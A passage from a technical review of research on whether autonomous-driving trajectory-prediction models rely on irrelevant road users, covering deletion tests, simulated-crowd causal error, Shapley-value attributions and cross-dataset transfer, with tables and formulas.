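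A real change in driving that no labeller would notice could be as large as the typical change in the models' error found in 2022. Suppose a driver is travelling at 10 metres a second and would go 1% faster on an emptier road. He would be 0.1 metres further along after one second and 0.8 metres after eight. The Waymo scores average the displacement over the first 3, 5 and 8 seconds, then take the mean of those three averages, which here is about 0.27 metres. The largest Abs(Δ) after deleting all non-causal agents was 0.226 metres.

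This means that a small change in minADE after a deletion is weak evidence of a mistake, as is the 2 to 8% average loss of accuracy. But the models weren't necessarily responding correctly. To do so, they would have had to shift their forecasts in the right direction by about the right amount, and their ordinary errors were between 0.25 and 0.90 metres.

The largest failures are harder to explain this way. Less traffic would not give a driver a reason to turn right on a straight road with nowhere to turn. For the error to change by several metres, agents that all five labellers left out would also have to influence the driver strongly.

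### Average causal error

In a simulation, researchers can avoid the problem by comparing a model's reaction with the true one. Rahimi and colleagues' measure, the average causal error, is

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big|\,\lVert \hat{y} - \hat{y}^{\,i}\rVert - \mathcal{E}_i\,\Big|$$

where $K$ is the number of neighbours, $\hat{y}$ is the forecast for the full scene, $\hat{y}^{\,i}$ is the forecast without neighbour $i$, and $\mathcal{E}_i$ is that neighbour's true influence. If removing a neighbour moves the target's real path by 0.5 and the forecast by 0.1, the error is 0.4. The measure compares only the sizes of the two shifts, so a forecast that moves by the right distance in the wrong direction gets a perfect score.

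Across the six models in the revised paper, the error was 0.024 to 0.049 for non-causal neighbours, 0.330 to 0.723 for directly causal ones and 0.354 to 0.724 for indirectly causal ones. The table gives the results for five of the models. Prediction error is the average distance between the forecast and the true path. The last column, calculated from the others, is the non-causal error divided by the prediction error.

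| Model | Prediction error | ACE, non-causal | ACE, direct | ACE, indirect | Non-causal ACE as share of prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-LSTM | 0.329 | 0.027 | 0.532 | 0.614 | 8% |
| S-LSTM | 0.314 | 0.031 | 0.463 | 0.523 | 10% |
| Trajectron++ | 0.312 | 0.024 | 0.479 | 0.568 | 8% |
| STGCNN | 0.307 | 0.049 | 0.330 | 0.354 | 16% |
| AutoBot | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.595 | 0.616 | 18% |

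Rahimi and colleagues say the errors are ten times smaller for non-causal neighbours than for causal ones. In the table, the ratio for directly causal neighbours ranges from about 7 for STGCNN to 20 for Trajectron++. They take this difference as a counterargument to the 2022 result, and suggest that researchers pay more attention to how models respond to agents that matter.

Part of that gap comes from the measure itself. A model that ignored every neighbour would have an average error of at least 0.1 for causal neighbours but below 0.02 for non-causal ones, because their true influence is below 0.02 by definition. A low non-causal error therefore does not show that a model can tell which neighbours matter. Jost and colleagues estimated each agent's contribution to forecasts on the Waymo data and concluded that their model could not identify the non-causal agents.

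All six models also did worse on non-causal neighbours than a model that ignored every neighbour, so they must have responded too strongly to at least some of them. This supports link 1 of the overfitting explanation, the claim that models use non-causal agents.

The overreaction in simulation isn't obviously smaller than in driving, relative to ordinary prediction error. For the models in the table, removing one person caused an overreaction equal to 8 to 18% of that error. In the 2022 driving study, deleting a handful of non-causal agents changed the minADE by 8 to 16%. The two measures differ, since a forecast can move without its error changing, but the results are similar enough that it's hard to treat the simulation as a refutation.

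Removing one person from a simulated crowd of 13 leaves 12, which is an ordinary number for these scenes, so unusually empty scenes can't explain the models' small reactions to non-causal neighbours. It is still unknown whether emptiness causes the larger failures in driving, because Rahimi and colleagues did not measure the models' errors after removing whole groups.

### Whether models underestimate the agents that matter

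Rahimi and colleagues plotted AutoBot's reactions against the true influences to see whether the model reacts too little or too much. The average causal error does not show this because it ignores the direction of a mistake. A perfect model's plot would have a slope of 1. AutoBot often reacted too weakly, especially to indirectly causal neighbours.

This result is for one model, and some of the shortfall may be unavoidable. The simulated people move towards fixed destinations, but the models are given only eight time steps of past movement and have to predict the next twelve. Suppose a neighbour is equally likely to cross the target's path, which would shift the target by 0.6, or to turn away, which would have no effect. If nothing in the past movement shows which will happen, the forecast with the lowest mean squared error shifts the target by 0.3 in both cases. Even this best possible forecast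 underestimates the influence of neighbours who cross and overestimates the influence of those who turn away.

Indirect influence is also rare in the training data. The 20,000 scenes contain about 9,600 indirectly causal neighbours and 167,000 directly causal ones. AutoBot may react weakly to indirectly causal neighbours because of a limit in its design, as Rahimi and colleagues suggest, or because it was trained on too few examples of them.

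The biggest gap in the evidence for the overfitting explanation is that Rahimi and colleagues did not measure overfitting or compare models that overfitted to different degrees. Their results therefore do not test link 2, the claim that overfitted models use non-causal agents more. The simulator would suit such a test well. Researchers could train the same model on 200, 2,000 and 20,000 scenes and see whether its reaction to non-causal neighbours shrinks along with the gap between training and test error. They could also plant a shortcut, for example by arranging bystanders in a pattern that usually matches the target's destination.

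### From simulated crowds to roads

The crowds differ from traffic in ways that probably make irrelevant agents easier to ignore. About 11% of neighbours in the training scenes are non-causal, compared with 87% of agents in the labelled Waymo scenes. Many of the non-causal people are probably behind the target and out of its sight, so a model can learn to ignore them from their position alone. A parked car beside the road is harder to ignore because it might pull out.

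ORCA also imitates real pedestrians poorly. In the published version of *Sim to Real Causal Transfer* (2025), ORCA's forecasts on ETH-UCY, a set of recordings of real pedestrians, are wrong by 1.28 metres on average, compared with 0.51 for AutoBot. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the field of view may have produced unnatural movement, and suggest CausalCity, a driving simulator with known causal links between vehicles, as a more realistic next step. *CausalCity* (2021) reports that, in tests with that simulator, identifying which cars influence one another is harder when few of them do, as is usual in the Waymo data.

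Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, removed objects one at a time from more than 80,000 scenes in which a neural network called PlanT 2.0 planned a simulated car's path. They measured how much each object affected the network's plan, so the results can't be used to determine how a human driver would have responded.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also found that listing the same objects in a different order could change PlanT's plan, although the order carries no information about the road. Reordering changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres a second in 1% of cases, and moved the planned path by more than 1.5 metres in 1% of cases. The researchers therefore counted an object as relevant only if removing it had a larger effect than this. Other models may be less sensitive to order, but when deleting an agent changes a forecast, the model has not necessarily learned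 a link to that agent.

### Training a model to rank its neighbours

Rahimi and colleagues also used the known influences to train AutoBot. Their method compares the model's internal representation of the full scene, a list of numbers $p$, with its representation $p_i$ when neighbour $i$ is missing. The distance between them is

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{p \cdot p_i}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert p_i\rVert}$$

If neighbour A has less influence than neighbour B, removing A should change the representation less. An extra loss term penalises the model when it ranks a pair of neighbours in the wrong order or almost ties them. A simpler version of the method only separates causal from non-causal neighbours, so it treats slight and strong influences alike.

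The ranking version reduced the average causal error at every level of true influence. The researchers then tested it on two kinds of unfamiliar scene. One had about 30 people, with more of them close to the target and behind it, and the other had about 21 people in a narrow street. Averaged over five training runs, its prediction errors were generally lower than those from ordinary training, the simpler version, and the 2022 study's remedy of randomly dropping non-causal neighbours during training.

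Dropping irrelevant neighbours in training might have been expected to help most if reliance on them were the main reason for failure in unfamiliar scenes. But the average training scene had only 1.31 such neighbours to drop, so this comparison is weak evidence about driving.

The benefit also appeared with real pedestrians. Rahimi and colleagues trained AutoBot to forecast the ETH-UCY recordings while also training it to rank neighbours in the simulated crowds. The table gives the average prediction error in metres.

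| Share of real data | Real data only | Simulated scenes added | Simulated scenes with non-causal neighbours dropped | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.539 | 0.516 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.499 |
| 100% | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.494 |

Ranking with a quarter of the real data matched ordinary training on all of it. Its advantage over ordinary training was 0.023 to 0.026 metres at every data size. If ranking worked mainly by preventing memorisation, this advantage should have shrunk as real data were added. It seems more likely that the simulated comparisons taught the model something about interaction that the recordings alone did not, although differences of a few millimetres could be noise.

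The gain may be smaller for models that output several candidate paths, as driving models do. On JRDB, a dataset of people recorded around a robot, ranking reduced the error of another model, Multi-Transmotion, by 10% when it made one forecast and by 3% when it made five.

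## Measurements of which agents a model relies on

Deleting all irrelevant agents at once shows how strongly a model reacts to the group, but not which agents it relied on. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide a model's error among the agents in a scene. Researchers using them found in 2021 that models of the time barely used other agents, and in 2026 that newer models use them in ways that vary between training runs.

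### Dividing the error among agents

To calculate an agent's Shapley value, researchers add the agents to an empty scene one at a time and record how much the model's error changes when they add that agent. They average this change over every possible order. Suppose the target has two neighbours, A and B. The model's error is 2.0 metres with neither, 1.2 with only A, 2.2 with only B and 1.6 with both.

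| Order | Change when A arrives (m) | Change when B arrives (m) |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| B, then A | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.7 | +0.3 |

A helps the forecast and B harms it. The two values add up to −0.4 metres, the difference that both neighbours make together.

With $n$ neighbours, the value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

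where $S$ runs over every group of agents that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's error when it sees only that group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ arrive before $i$.

When either of two cars approaching a T-junction is enough to make a driver wait, removing only one may not change the model's error. Shapley values avoid this problem by averaging each car's effect on the error over every order in which the cars can be added. If the error is 3 metres with neither car and 1 metre with one or both, each car has a Shapley value of −1 metre, and together they account for the whole 2-metre improvement.

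The method doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar scenes, because every order of adding agents starts from an empty road. With 24 neighbours, a quarter of the additions happen when fewer than six others are present. An agent could therefore score as helpful only because adding it makes the scene more familiar. Exact values for 24 neighbours would also require running the model on nearly 17 million groups, so researchers usually estimate them from a random sample of orders.

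### Models that ignored their neighbours

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) applied Shapley values to three existing prediction models and a modified version of one of them, Trajectron++. They used the driving dataset nuScenes, two datasets of pedestrians and other road users, and recordings of professional basketball. They took the contribution of the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged it over scenes.

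On all the datasets except basketball, this score was close to zero, and the target's own past movement accounted for nearly all of the models' performance. A random agent copied in from another time or place scored about the same as a real neighbour. Trajectron++'s minADE on nuScenes stayed at 0.49 metres with every neighbour removed. Makansi and colleagues also retrained Trajectron++ without neighbours on one of the pedestrian datasets, and its average error did not change.

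The models did use neighbours when predicting the movement of basketball players, who constantly react to one another. Removing the neighbours raised Trajectron++'s error by 36%, and raised the error of the modified version, which could treat each neighbour separately, by 57%. The models could therefore learn interactions, but interactions matter less in the road and pavement datasets. Most people in those recordings keep walking or driving as they were, so a forecast that extends their past movement is usually good enough.

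An earlier study of pedestrians had similar results. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) found that assuming a person will keep the same speed and direction gave an average error of 0.39 metres, compared with 0.44 metres for the best neural network that also made a single forecast. Giving networks the past tracks of nearby pedestrians made their predictions worse.

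These results count against link 1 of the overfitting explanation, the claim that models use non-causal agents, at least for the models and datasets tested. A model that ignores all its neighbours cannot be relying on irrelevant ones. Helpful and harmful neighbours are also unlikely to have cancelled out, because the score takes only the most helpful neighbour in each scene. If neighbours had changed forecasts in arbitrary directions, at least one would usually have helped by chance, and the score would have been clearly above zero.

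Soon afterwards, the deletion experiments on Waymo scenes found that models' predictions clearly changed when agents were removed. Part of the difference may come from the data, since the Waymo researchers had searched for scenes with interactions. But the models had also changed. QEANet, a newer model, uses neighbours even on nuScenes, where its error rises by 6% when they are all removed.

### Helpful and harmful agents in newer models

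That figure comes from Jost and colleagues, who calculated Shapley values for five recent models. They measured error by the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is high when a model gives the true path a low probability. Unlike minADE, NLL accounts for all the candidate paths and their likelihoods. Jost and colleagues call agents that lower the NLL "Super Agents" and those that raise it "Confounding Agents".

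The insertion test starts with no neighbouring agents and adds them back in order, from the most helpful to the most harmful. QEANet's error on validation scenes falls as the test adds the small number of helpful agents, then rises most of the way back to its starting level as it adds the many harmful ones.

The table gives the minADE at both ends of this curve and at its lowest point, with the corresponding results for the other models. The last column, calculated from the other columns, is the share of the helpful agents' benefit that is lost when the harmful agents are also present.

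| Model and training data | All agents (m) | Only helpful agents (m) | No agents (m) | Benefit cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 | 59% |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 | 46% |
| MTR, 20% of Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 | 3% |
| EDA, 20% of Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 | 3% |
| BeTop, all of Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 | 25% |

Jost and colleagues conclude that the good and bad contributions of neighbours nearly cancel out, leaving only marginal gains. This fits QEANet but not MTR, whose error is 22% lower with all neighbours than with none.

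Even that comparison may overstate how much the neighbours help prediction. The models had trained on scenes with traffic, so some of their error on empty roads may come from the unfamiliar setting. Retraining each model without neighbours, as Makansi and colleagues did for Trajectron++, would show how much the neighbours improve its predictions.

### Choosing agents with hindsight

Jost and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could use the helpful agents alone to make better forecasts on the road, because identifying them requires knowing the path the driver later took. Because the selection uses that path, some of the improvement is also built into the method.

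Agents that carry no information could still produce an insertion curve with the same U shape as QEANet's. If a model learned nothing from its ten neighbours, and each raised or lowered its error by 0.02 metres with equal probability, the error with all ten present would on average be the same as with none. Keeping only the agents that happened to lower the error would leave about five and reduce the error by about 0.10 metres.

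If hindsight matters, the improvement should be largest on the measure used to decide which agents to keep. For LAformer, the harmful agents cancel 75% of the benefit in NLL, 46% in minADE over the best ten paths, and 12% in minADE over the best five. For QEANet, the figures are 67%, 59% and 46%. The published comparison omits NLL results for MTR and EDA, so their 3% may understate how much the harmful agents affect those models.

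A model can also be right to use an agent that turns out to be harmful. Suppose a driver brakes in 30% of scenes where a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and in 5% of scenes overall. A good model raises its probability of braking from 5% to 30% when a pedestrian is there. This makes the NLL worse by 0.31 in the 70% of cases where the driver carries on, and improves it by 1.79 in the other 30%. The pedestrian is a "Confounding Agent" in most of these scenes, yet taking the pedestrian into account improves the NLL by 0.32 on average. The existence of harmful agents is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model, and the number of them is even weaker evidence.

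Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar difficulty in *What Do They See?*, which tests Alpamayo 1, an Nvidia model that plans a path from camera images. They used an image generator to paint out one object at a time from 210 nuScenes photographs, which keeps the scene more ordinary than deleting all its traffic. In 49.3% of cases, the model's best path moved closer to the human driver's. They interpret this to mean that the model responds to the whole scene and does not simply track the most safety-critical object. But Alpamayo samples its paths at random, so about half the removals would seem to help even if the objects had no effect.

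### Training scenes and validation scenes

Comparing training and validation scenes is less vulnerable to the hindsight problem, because the researchers choose the helpful agents the same way in both. Jost and colleagues ran the insertion test on both sets with QEANet. The harmful agents had a much stronger effect on the validation scenes, where they almost cancelled out the helpful ones. The researchers say this "hints at overfitting on irrelevant information".

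This is some of the most direct evidence for memorised patterns. An agent that the model uses because of a memorised pattern should improve predictions in the training scenes and worsen them in other scenes, while an agent it uses as part of a shortcut should help about equally in both. Memorisation is also plausible because nuScenes is small, with about 1,000 recordings of 20 seconds each.

However, the result does not show that the memorised information came from irrelevant agents. A model could also use the exact track of a relevant agent, such as the pedestrian at the kerb, to memorise what happened next in a scene. Including him would then rarely worsen predictions in training, where the model has already learned whether the driver braked, but often would in validation. Researchers would have to run the test separately for causal and non-causal agents to distinguish these explanations,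 but the human labels of causal agents cover only Waymo scenes.

The test also covers one model at one stage of training. It shows that agents contribute to the gap between training and validation performance, but not whether they do more harm as the model overfits. Repeating it on early and late checkpoints would test link 2, the claim that overfitted models use non-causal agents more.

The results for the other models don't settle whether harmful agents are mainly a product of memorisation. If they are, they should matter less in models trained on more data. MTR and EDA fit this prediction, since they trained on a fifth of the Waymo data, about 97,000 scenes, and their gap almost vanishes. But BeTop trained on all of the Waymo data, and harmful agents still cancelled a quarter of the benefit.

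BeTop is not directly comparable with MTR, because BeTop forecasts two interacting road users together and was scored on scenes selected for such interactions. For MTR and EDA, Jost and colleagues left out scenes with more than 24 agents to save computation, and those are the scenes where many small harmful effects are most likely to add up. Training one of these models on different amounts of data and repeating the insertion test on the same scenes would be much more informative than comparing the models with each other.

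### Copies of a model that disagree

Jost and colleagues also trained QEANet five times on the same data from different random starting points, and counted for how many of the five copies each agent was helpful. The copies agreed barely more than chance would predict. If coin tosses determined the results, all five copies would agree on about 6% of agents and split three to two on 62.5%.

When the researchers instead ran one copy five times with different random seeds, most agents were either helpful or harmful every time. The disagreement between copies therefore comes from training and is not just noise in the forecasts. (Alpamayo was less steady. Across three runs of the same model, Panda and colleagues found that only 40% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed among the top three.)

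Feature importance is also unstable in neural networks from other fields. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that retraining a network on data from online courses changed the importance of its input features much more than rerunning the explanation method did. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) found that changing the random seed, or a single training example, can alter which features a network relies on. Such instability seems common, so driving models probably have it too.

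If all five copies had learned the same shortcut, the same agents should usually help or harm all of them, so a common shortcut seems unlikely to explain this much disagreement. The copies could have memorised different patterns, because a large network can fit the same training scenes in many ways. They could also differ in arbitrary reactions that training neither rewarded nor removed.

But all five copies were trained on the same data, with the same coincidences, so comparing them is a weaker test than retraining on separate samples. Their disagreement shows that the data don't determine how the model uses neighbours, though it doesn't by itself show that the model fitted coincidences in its sample.

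The count also gives every agent equal weight, so it could look random even if all five copies matched on the three agents that mattered and differed only on thirty with tiny effects. Another problem is that an agent may shift two copies' forecasts in the same way but reduce one's error and increase the other's. Suppose one copy's forecast is 0.2 metres too far left and another's is 0.2 metres too far right. A parked car that shifts both 0.1 metres to the right reduces the first copy's error and increases the second's, although both learned the same response to it. Recording the direction and size of each shift would avoid both problems.

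In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 image and data classifiers that differed only in random choices such as the initial weights. Equally accurate networks often gave the same answer for different apparent reasons, but the researchers similarly caution that this is not conclusive evidence of different internal mechanisms.

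More training data might make the copies agree more. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) found that equally good models increasingly agreed about which features mattered as the training sample grew, although it did not test neural networks. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this for models of the same type, because they converge on the same predictions. If driving models also agreed more with more data, that would suggest that scarce data had caused their disagreement. The only sign so far is discouraging, because copies of MTR also agreed little after training on about 97,000 scenes.

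### Comparison with human labels

Jost and colleagues then compared the five copies of MTR with the human labels for Waymo scenes. Causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to help the forecast, and many of them harmed it. Non-causal agents helped or harmed it about as often as chance would predict. They conclude that MTR does not prioritise the agents that matter.

Their own deletion test suggests otherwise, since removing the causal agents changed MTR's minADE almost five times as much as removing the non-causal ones. The two results are compatible because the comparison with labels counts only whether each agent helped, whereas the deletion test measures how much the error changed. A good model might still react very slightly to a parked car, and that reaction would reduce the error about half the time. If MTR had learned to nearly ignore non-causal agents, its results for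 them would therefore be close to chance. Some causal agents made the forecast worse, but that isn't clear evidence of failure either, because a pedestrian who might step into the road but doesn't will raise the NLL of even the best forecast.

The sizes of some contributions are more worrying. Causal agents that helped all five copies lowered the NLL by only about 0.5 on average, while non-causal agents that harmed all five raised it by more than 4. With natural logarithms, a rise of 4 means that the model assigned the driver's true path about one fiftieth of the probability it otherwise would have. Chance alone would put about 3% of agents in the group that harms every copy, but it does not explain why their effect is so large. The cause could be a shortcut that all the copies learned or a coincidence in the training scenes they shared. A few extreme scenes may also dominate the average,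 because the NLL has no upper limit.

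## Failures in unfamiliar cities, on altered roads and in traffic

A self-driving vehicle may well enter a city that its training data did not cover, which makes unfamiliar cities a more realistic test than deleting cars from a scene. Researchers imitate the move to a new city by training a model on one company's recordings and testing it on another's. The error usually rises and sometimes more than doubles. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues blame overfitting for both this kind of failure and the sensitivity to small perturbations.

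Memorising patterns in the training scenes raises a model's error on new scenes from the same dataset as well as on scenes from elsewhere, so it is a poor explanation for the gap between the two. One exception is when the model has by chance put weight on a feature that hardly varies in the training dataset but varies more elsewhere. A shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts well in the training dataset but not elsewhere, is a better candidate. But a model can also do badly elsewhere because the roads, drivers or recording equipment are different.

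### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) converted nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo data to a common format. They trained three models on each dataset and tested them on all three datasets. The models were AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), Wayformer (16.5 million) and MTR (60.1 million). Each received two seconds of a vehicle's past motion and predicted the next six.

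The main measure uses the candidate path that ends closest to the vehicle's true final position. The score is the distance between those two endpoints in metres plus $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to that path. For example, a path that ends 1.5 metres away and has a probability of 0.4 scores 1.86. Lower scores are better. Each cell of the table lists the score for MTR first and AutoBot second.

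| Training data | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (32,000 paths) | 2.86 / 3.36 | 4.50 / 4.48 | 7.38 / 6.89 |
| Argoverse 2 (180,000) | 3.72 / 4.35 | 2.08 / 2.51 | 4.68 / 4.43 |
| Waymo (1.8 million) | 3.10 / 3.73 | 3.63 / 3.23 | 2.13 / 2.47 |
| All three | 2.27 / 3.07 | 1.99 / 2.54 | 2.13 / 2.47 |

MTR's error on Argoverse 2 was 75% higher after training on Waymo than after training on Argoverse 2 itself, although the Waymo set was ten times as large. Models trained on Waymo still transferred better than those trained on the other datasets. Dataset size was not the only reason, since training on Waymo also gave better transfer when Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 samples from each dataset.

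In the same experiment, increasing the training set from 30,000 Waymo samples to 1.8 million lowered AutoBot's error by 23% on Waymo scenes, 20% on Argoverse 2 and 16% on nuScenes. The extra data helped nearly as much on the other two datasets as on Waymo. But AutoBot's error on Argoverse 2 was still 3.23 after training on all the Waymo data, compared with 2.90 after training on only 30,000 Argoverse 2 samples, so the local data had some advantage that sixty times as many Waymo samples did not provide.

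Training on more datasets seems to help partly because it gives the model more examples of particular manoeuvres. Turns make up about twice as large a share of the paths in the Waymo data as in the other two datasets. When MTR was trained on all three datasets instead of nuScenes alone, its error on nuScenes fell from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns and from 4.82 to 3.53 for right turns. For straight driving it fell only from 2.58 to 2.31, and for stationary vehicles it rose slightly. A model trained on few left turns will predict them badly whether or not it relies on irrelevant cars. This is similar to the sparse-scene explanation for the deletion results, in which the rare training examples are empty roads.

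Some of the loss could also come from remaining differences in how each company records and labels its data. To exclude these, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in a single dataset, nuPlan. The model trained on Pittsburgh scored 2.4 in Pittsburgh, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore. The model trained on Singapore scored 2.1 in Singapore and 4.9 in Pittsburgh.

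Singapore drives on the left, so a model trained there that has learned that oncoming traffic is on the right has learned a real driving rule, but one that doesn't hold in Pittsburgh. The side of the road people drive on affects where a driver goes, so this failure is not evidence that the model relied on a spurious feature. The results for the two American cities are harder to explain. The Boston model scored 4.1 in Pittsburgh, compared with 2.2 in Boston, while the Pittsburgh model did only slightly worse in Boston than in Pittsburgh.

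### Whether the best model at home loses most away

If models score well on one dataset by exploiting its quirks, the models that score highest on it should see their scores drop the most on other datasets. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) ask whether leading models succeed because they "adapt to each dataset specifically, i.e., over-fit". This is a looser sense of overfitting than the strict one, since a model can adapt to a dataset's quirks and still do well on its validation scenes.

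An earlier experiment trained models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2 instead. Yao's dissertation, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), reports results for both directions and reruns one of the models with more map data.

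To make the datasets comparable, the researchers gave every model five seconds of history, scored the first 4.1 seconds of each forecast and removed map information that Waymo lacks. They compared two leading models, QCNet and Forecast-MAE, with their own, Everything Polynomial (EP). Most models receive an agent's track as a list of recorded positions. EP uses a smooth curve defined by six points instead, and represents lanes and forecasts similarly. The EP-Q version learns to forecast every agent in the scene with equal weight, as QCNet does, while EP-F concentrates on one target agent per scene, as Forecast-MAE does.

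The table gives the minADE over six candidate paths, in metres.

| Model | Parameters | Argoverse 2 scenes, trained on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 scenes, trained on Waymo | Waymo scenes, trained on Waymo | Waymo scenes, trained on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 7.6 million | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.348 | 0.516 |
| Forecast-MAE | 1.9 million | 0.423 | 0.699 | 0.374 | 0.718 |
| EP-F | 0.3 million | 0.476 | 0.687 | 0.369 | 0.608 |
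| EP-Q | 0.3 million | 0.491 | 0.611 | 0.359 | 0.530 |

Among the four models trained on Argoverse 2, the most accurate on that dataset did not degrade the most on Waymo scenes. QCNet's error rose by 29% but was still the lowest of the four. Forecast-MAE, which ranked second on Argoverse 2, fell to last place after its error rose by 70%. EP-Q was the least accurate on Argoverse 2, but its error rose by only 8%.

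The ranking changes more when only each model's most likely path is scored. EP-Q went from last on its home dataset, with an error of 1.161 metres, to first on Waymo, with 1.139 metres. QCNet's error rose from 0.902 to 1.315 metres. Yao concludes that EP-Q was the strongest model in this direction, which is true for the most likely path but not for the best of six predicted paths.

In the other direction, QCNet was the most accurate model on familiar data and lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar data, though only narrowly. Its error rose by 0.330 metres, compared with 0.325 for Forecast-MAE and 0.252 for EP-Q. A model's rank on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar data, though a high rank does not reliably predict failure.

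### The surprising result about dataset size

Yao and colleagues report that EP-Q's error rose by 70% when it was trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, compared with 8% the other way round. They had expected models trained on Waymo to transfer better, because Waymo supplied 472,235 training scenes and Argoverse 2 only 199,908.

These percentages compare a model's error on one set of scenes with its error on another, so they also depend on which set is harder. The Argoverse 2 scenes were probably harder, because all four models had a higher minADE there than on Waymo even when they had trained on the dataset they were tested on. Lengthening Waymo's history from about one second to five also moved some of the difficult manoeuvres out of the period the models had to predict and into the history they were given.

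A fairer comparison keeps the test scenes fixed and changes only the training data. On Argoverse 2 scenes, training on Waymo instead of Argoverse 2 raised the error by 70% for QCNet, 65% for Forecast-MAE, 44% for EP-F and 24% for EP-Q. On Waymo scenes, training on Argoverse 2 instead of Waymo raised it by 48% for QCNet, 92% for Forecast-MAE, 65% for EP-F and 48% for EP-Q. By this measure, every model transferred better from Waymo except QCNet, which had to use a reduced map on Waymo because of memory limits.

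This agrees with *UniTraj*, where the same calculation for MTR gives a rise of 75% on Argoverse 2 scenes and 120% on Waymo scenes. The comparison is imperfect because the models trained on Argoverse 2 had learned to forecast six seconds ahead and the others only 4.1 seconds. This may have made the Argoverse 2 models somewhat less accurate on the shorter forecasts. But the difference between the test scenes seems to explain a good deal of the surprising result.

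Yao offers two further explanations but tests neither. The Waymo recordings are less noisy, so models trained on them were exposed to few noisy tracks, and the training settings had been tuned for Argoverse 2. Neither explanation involves irrelevant agents, since both could apply to a model given only the target's own track.

### Representation, augmentation and size

The comparison between models also suggests that forecasting every agent equally helped models trained on Argoverse 2 lose less accuracy on Waymo. It cut the rise in error from 0.217 to 0.116 metres for QCNet and from 0.143 to 0.039 metres for EP. Forecast-MAE's approach, which gives the other agents less weight and predicts a single path for each, did not reduce the rise.

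Training the model on every agent should make memorising harder, but it also exposes the model to a wider range of driving, including parked cars, slow cars and cars leaving in every direction. The experiments do not separate these two effects.

The benefit was less consistent after training on Waymo. It still helped EP, but QCNet's error rose by about a third of a metre with or without it. Yao and colleagues had blamed this on memory limits, which restricted QCNet to the 80 nearest map elements in each scene. Raising that number to 150 in the dissertation gave nearly the same result, so the restriction was probably not the main reason.

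EP's smooth curves also helped. When the models learned only from the target agents in Argoverse 2, the error on Waymo rose by 0.143 metres for EP, compared with 0.217 for QCNet and 0.279 for Forecast-MAE. EP is also far smaller, which alone could have explained the difference, so Yao and colleagues shrank the other two models to between 300,000 and 420,000 parameters. EP's error still rose less than theirs. A curve with six defining points cannot reproduce the jitter in a recorded track, so a model that receives only the curve cannot learn to use the jitter. If that is why EP transfers well, the spurious feature was jitter in the target's own track and had nothing to do with other road users.

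Another result resembles shortcut learning. Adding mirror images of the training scenes lowered the error of EP-F's most likely path from 1.08 to 1.06 metres on the dataset it was trained on, but raised it from 1.32 to 1.35 metres on Waymo. Developers who looked only at validation scores from the training dataset would have kept the change. The differences are small enough that retraining might reverse them.

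### Do the two kinds of failure go together?

None of these studies measured how much the same models reacted to irrelevant agents, so the closest comparison combines results from two sources. When Navarro and colleagues removed the non-causal agents from crowded Waymo scenes, AutoBot lost more accuracy than MTR or Wayformer. In *UniTraj*, AutoBot lost the least of the three when the models were trained on one dataset (Waymo or Argoverse 2) and tested on the other. On Argoverse 2 scenes, for example, training on Waymo instead of Argoverse 2 raised AutoBot's error by 29%, compared with 51% for Wayformer and 75% for MTR.

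If one fault caused both failures, the models should have ranked similarly in both studies. But three models are too few to settle the question, and the studies used different measures and training data.

The losses also differ in size. Deleting every non-causal agent reduced accuracy by 2 to 8% in the 2022 study, while changing the training dataset raised the error by 24 to 92% in the table above. The two could still have a common cause, because a misleading cue can raise the error more than a missing one. In the braking regression described earlier, with a penalty of 0.1, deleting the car in the next lane raises the excess error from 0.014 to 0.037. The excess error would be 0.057 in a city where that car brakes independently of the one ahead, and 0.100 if the two tended to brake at opposite times.

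Researchers could test the connection by deleting non-causal agents from the unfamiliar scenes. This should lower the error of a model trained on Argoverse 2 if it fails on Waymo because those agents mislead it, but should have little effect or increase the error if the cause is unfamiliar lanes. The human labels needed for this test exist only for Waymo's recording car, which Yao and colleagues excluded from their targets. Deleting only a few of the non-causal agents, as in the equal-number control, would keep the scenes from becoming unusually empty.

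### Correlations that change from place to place

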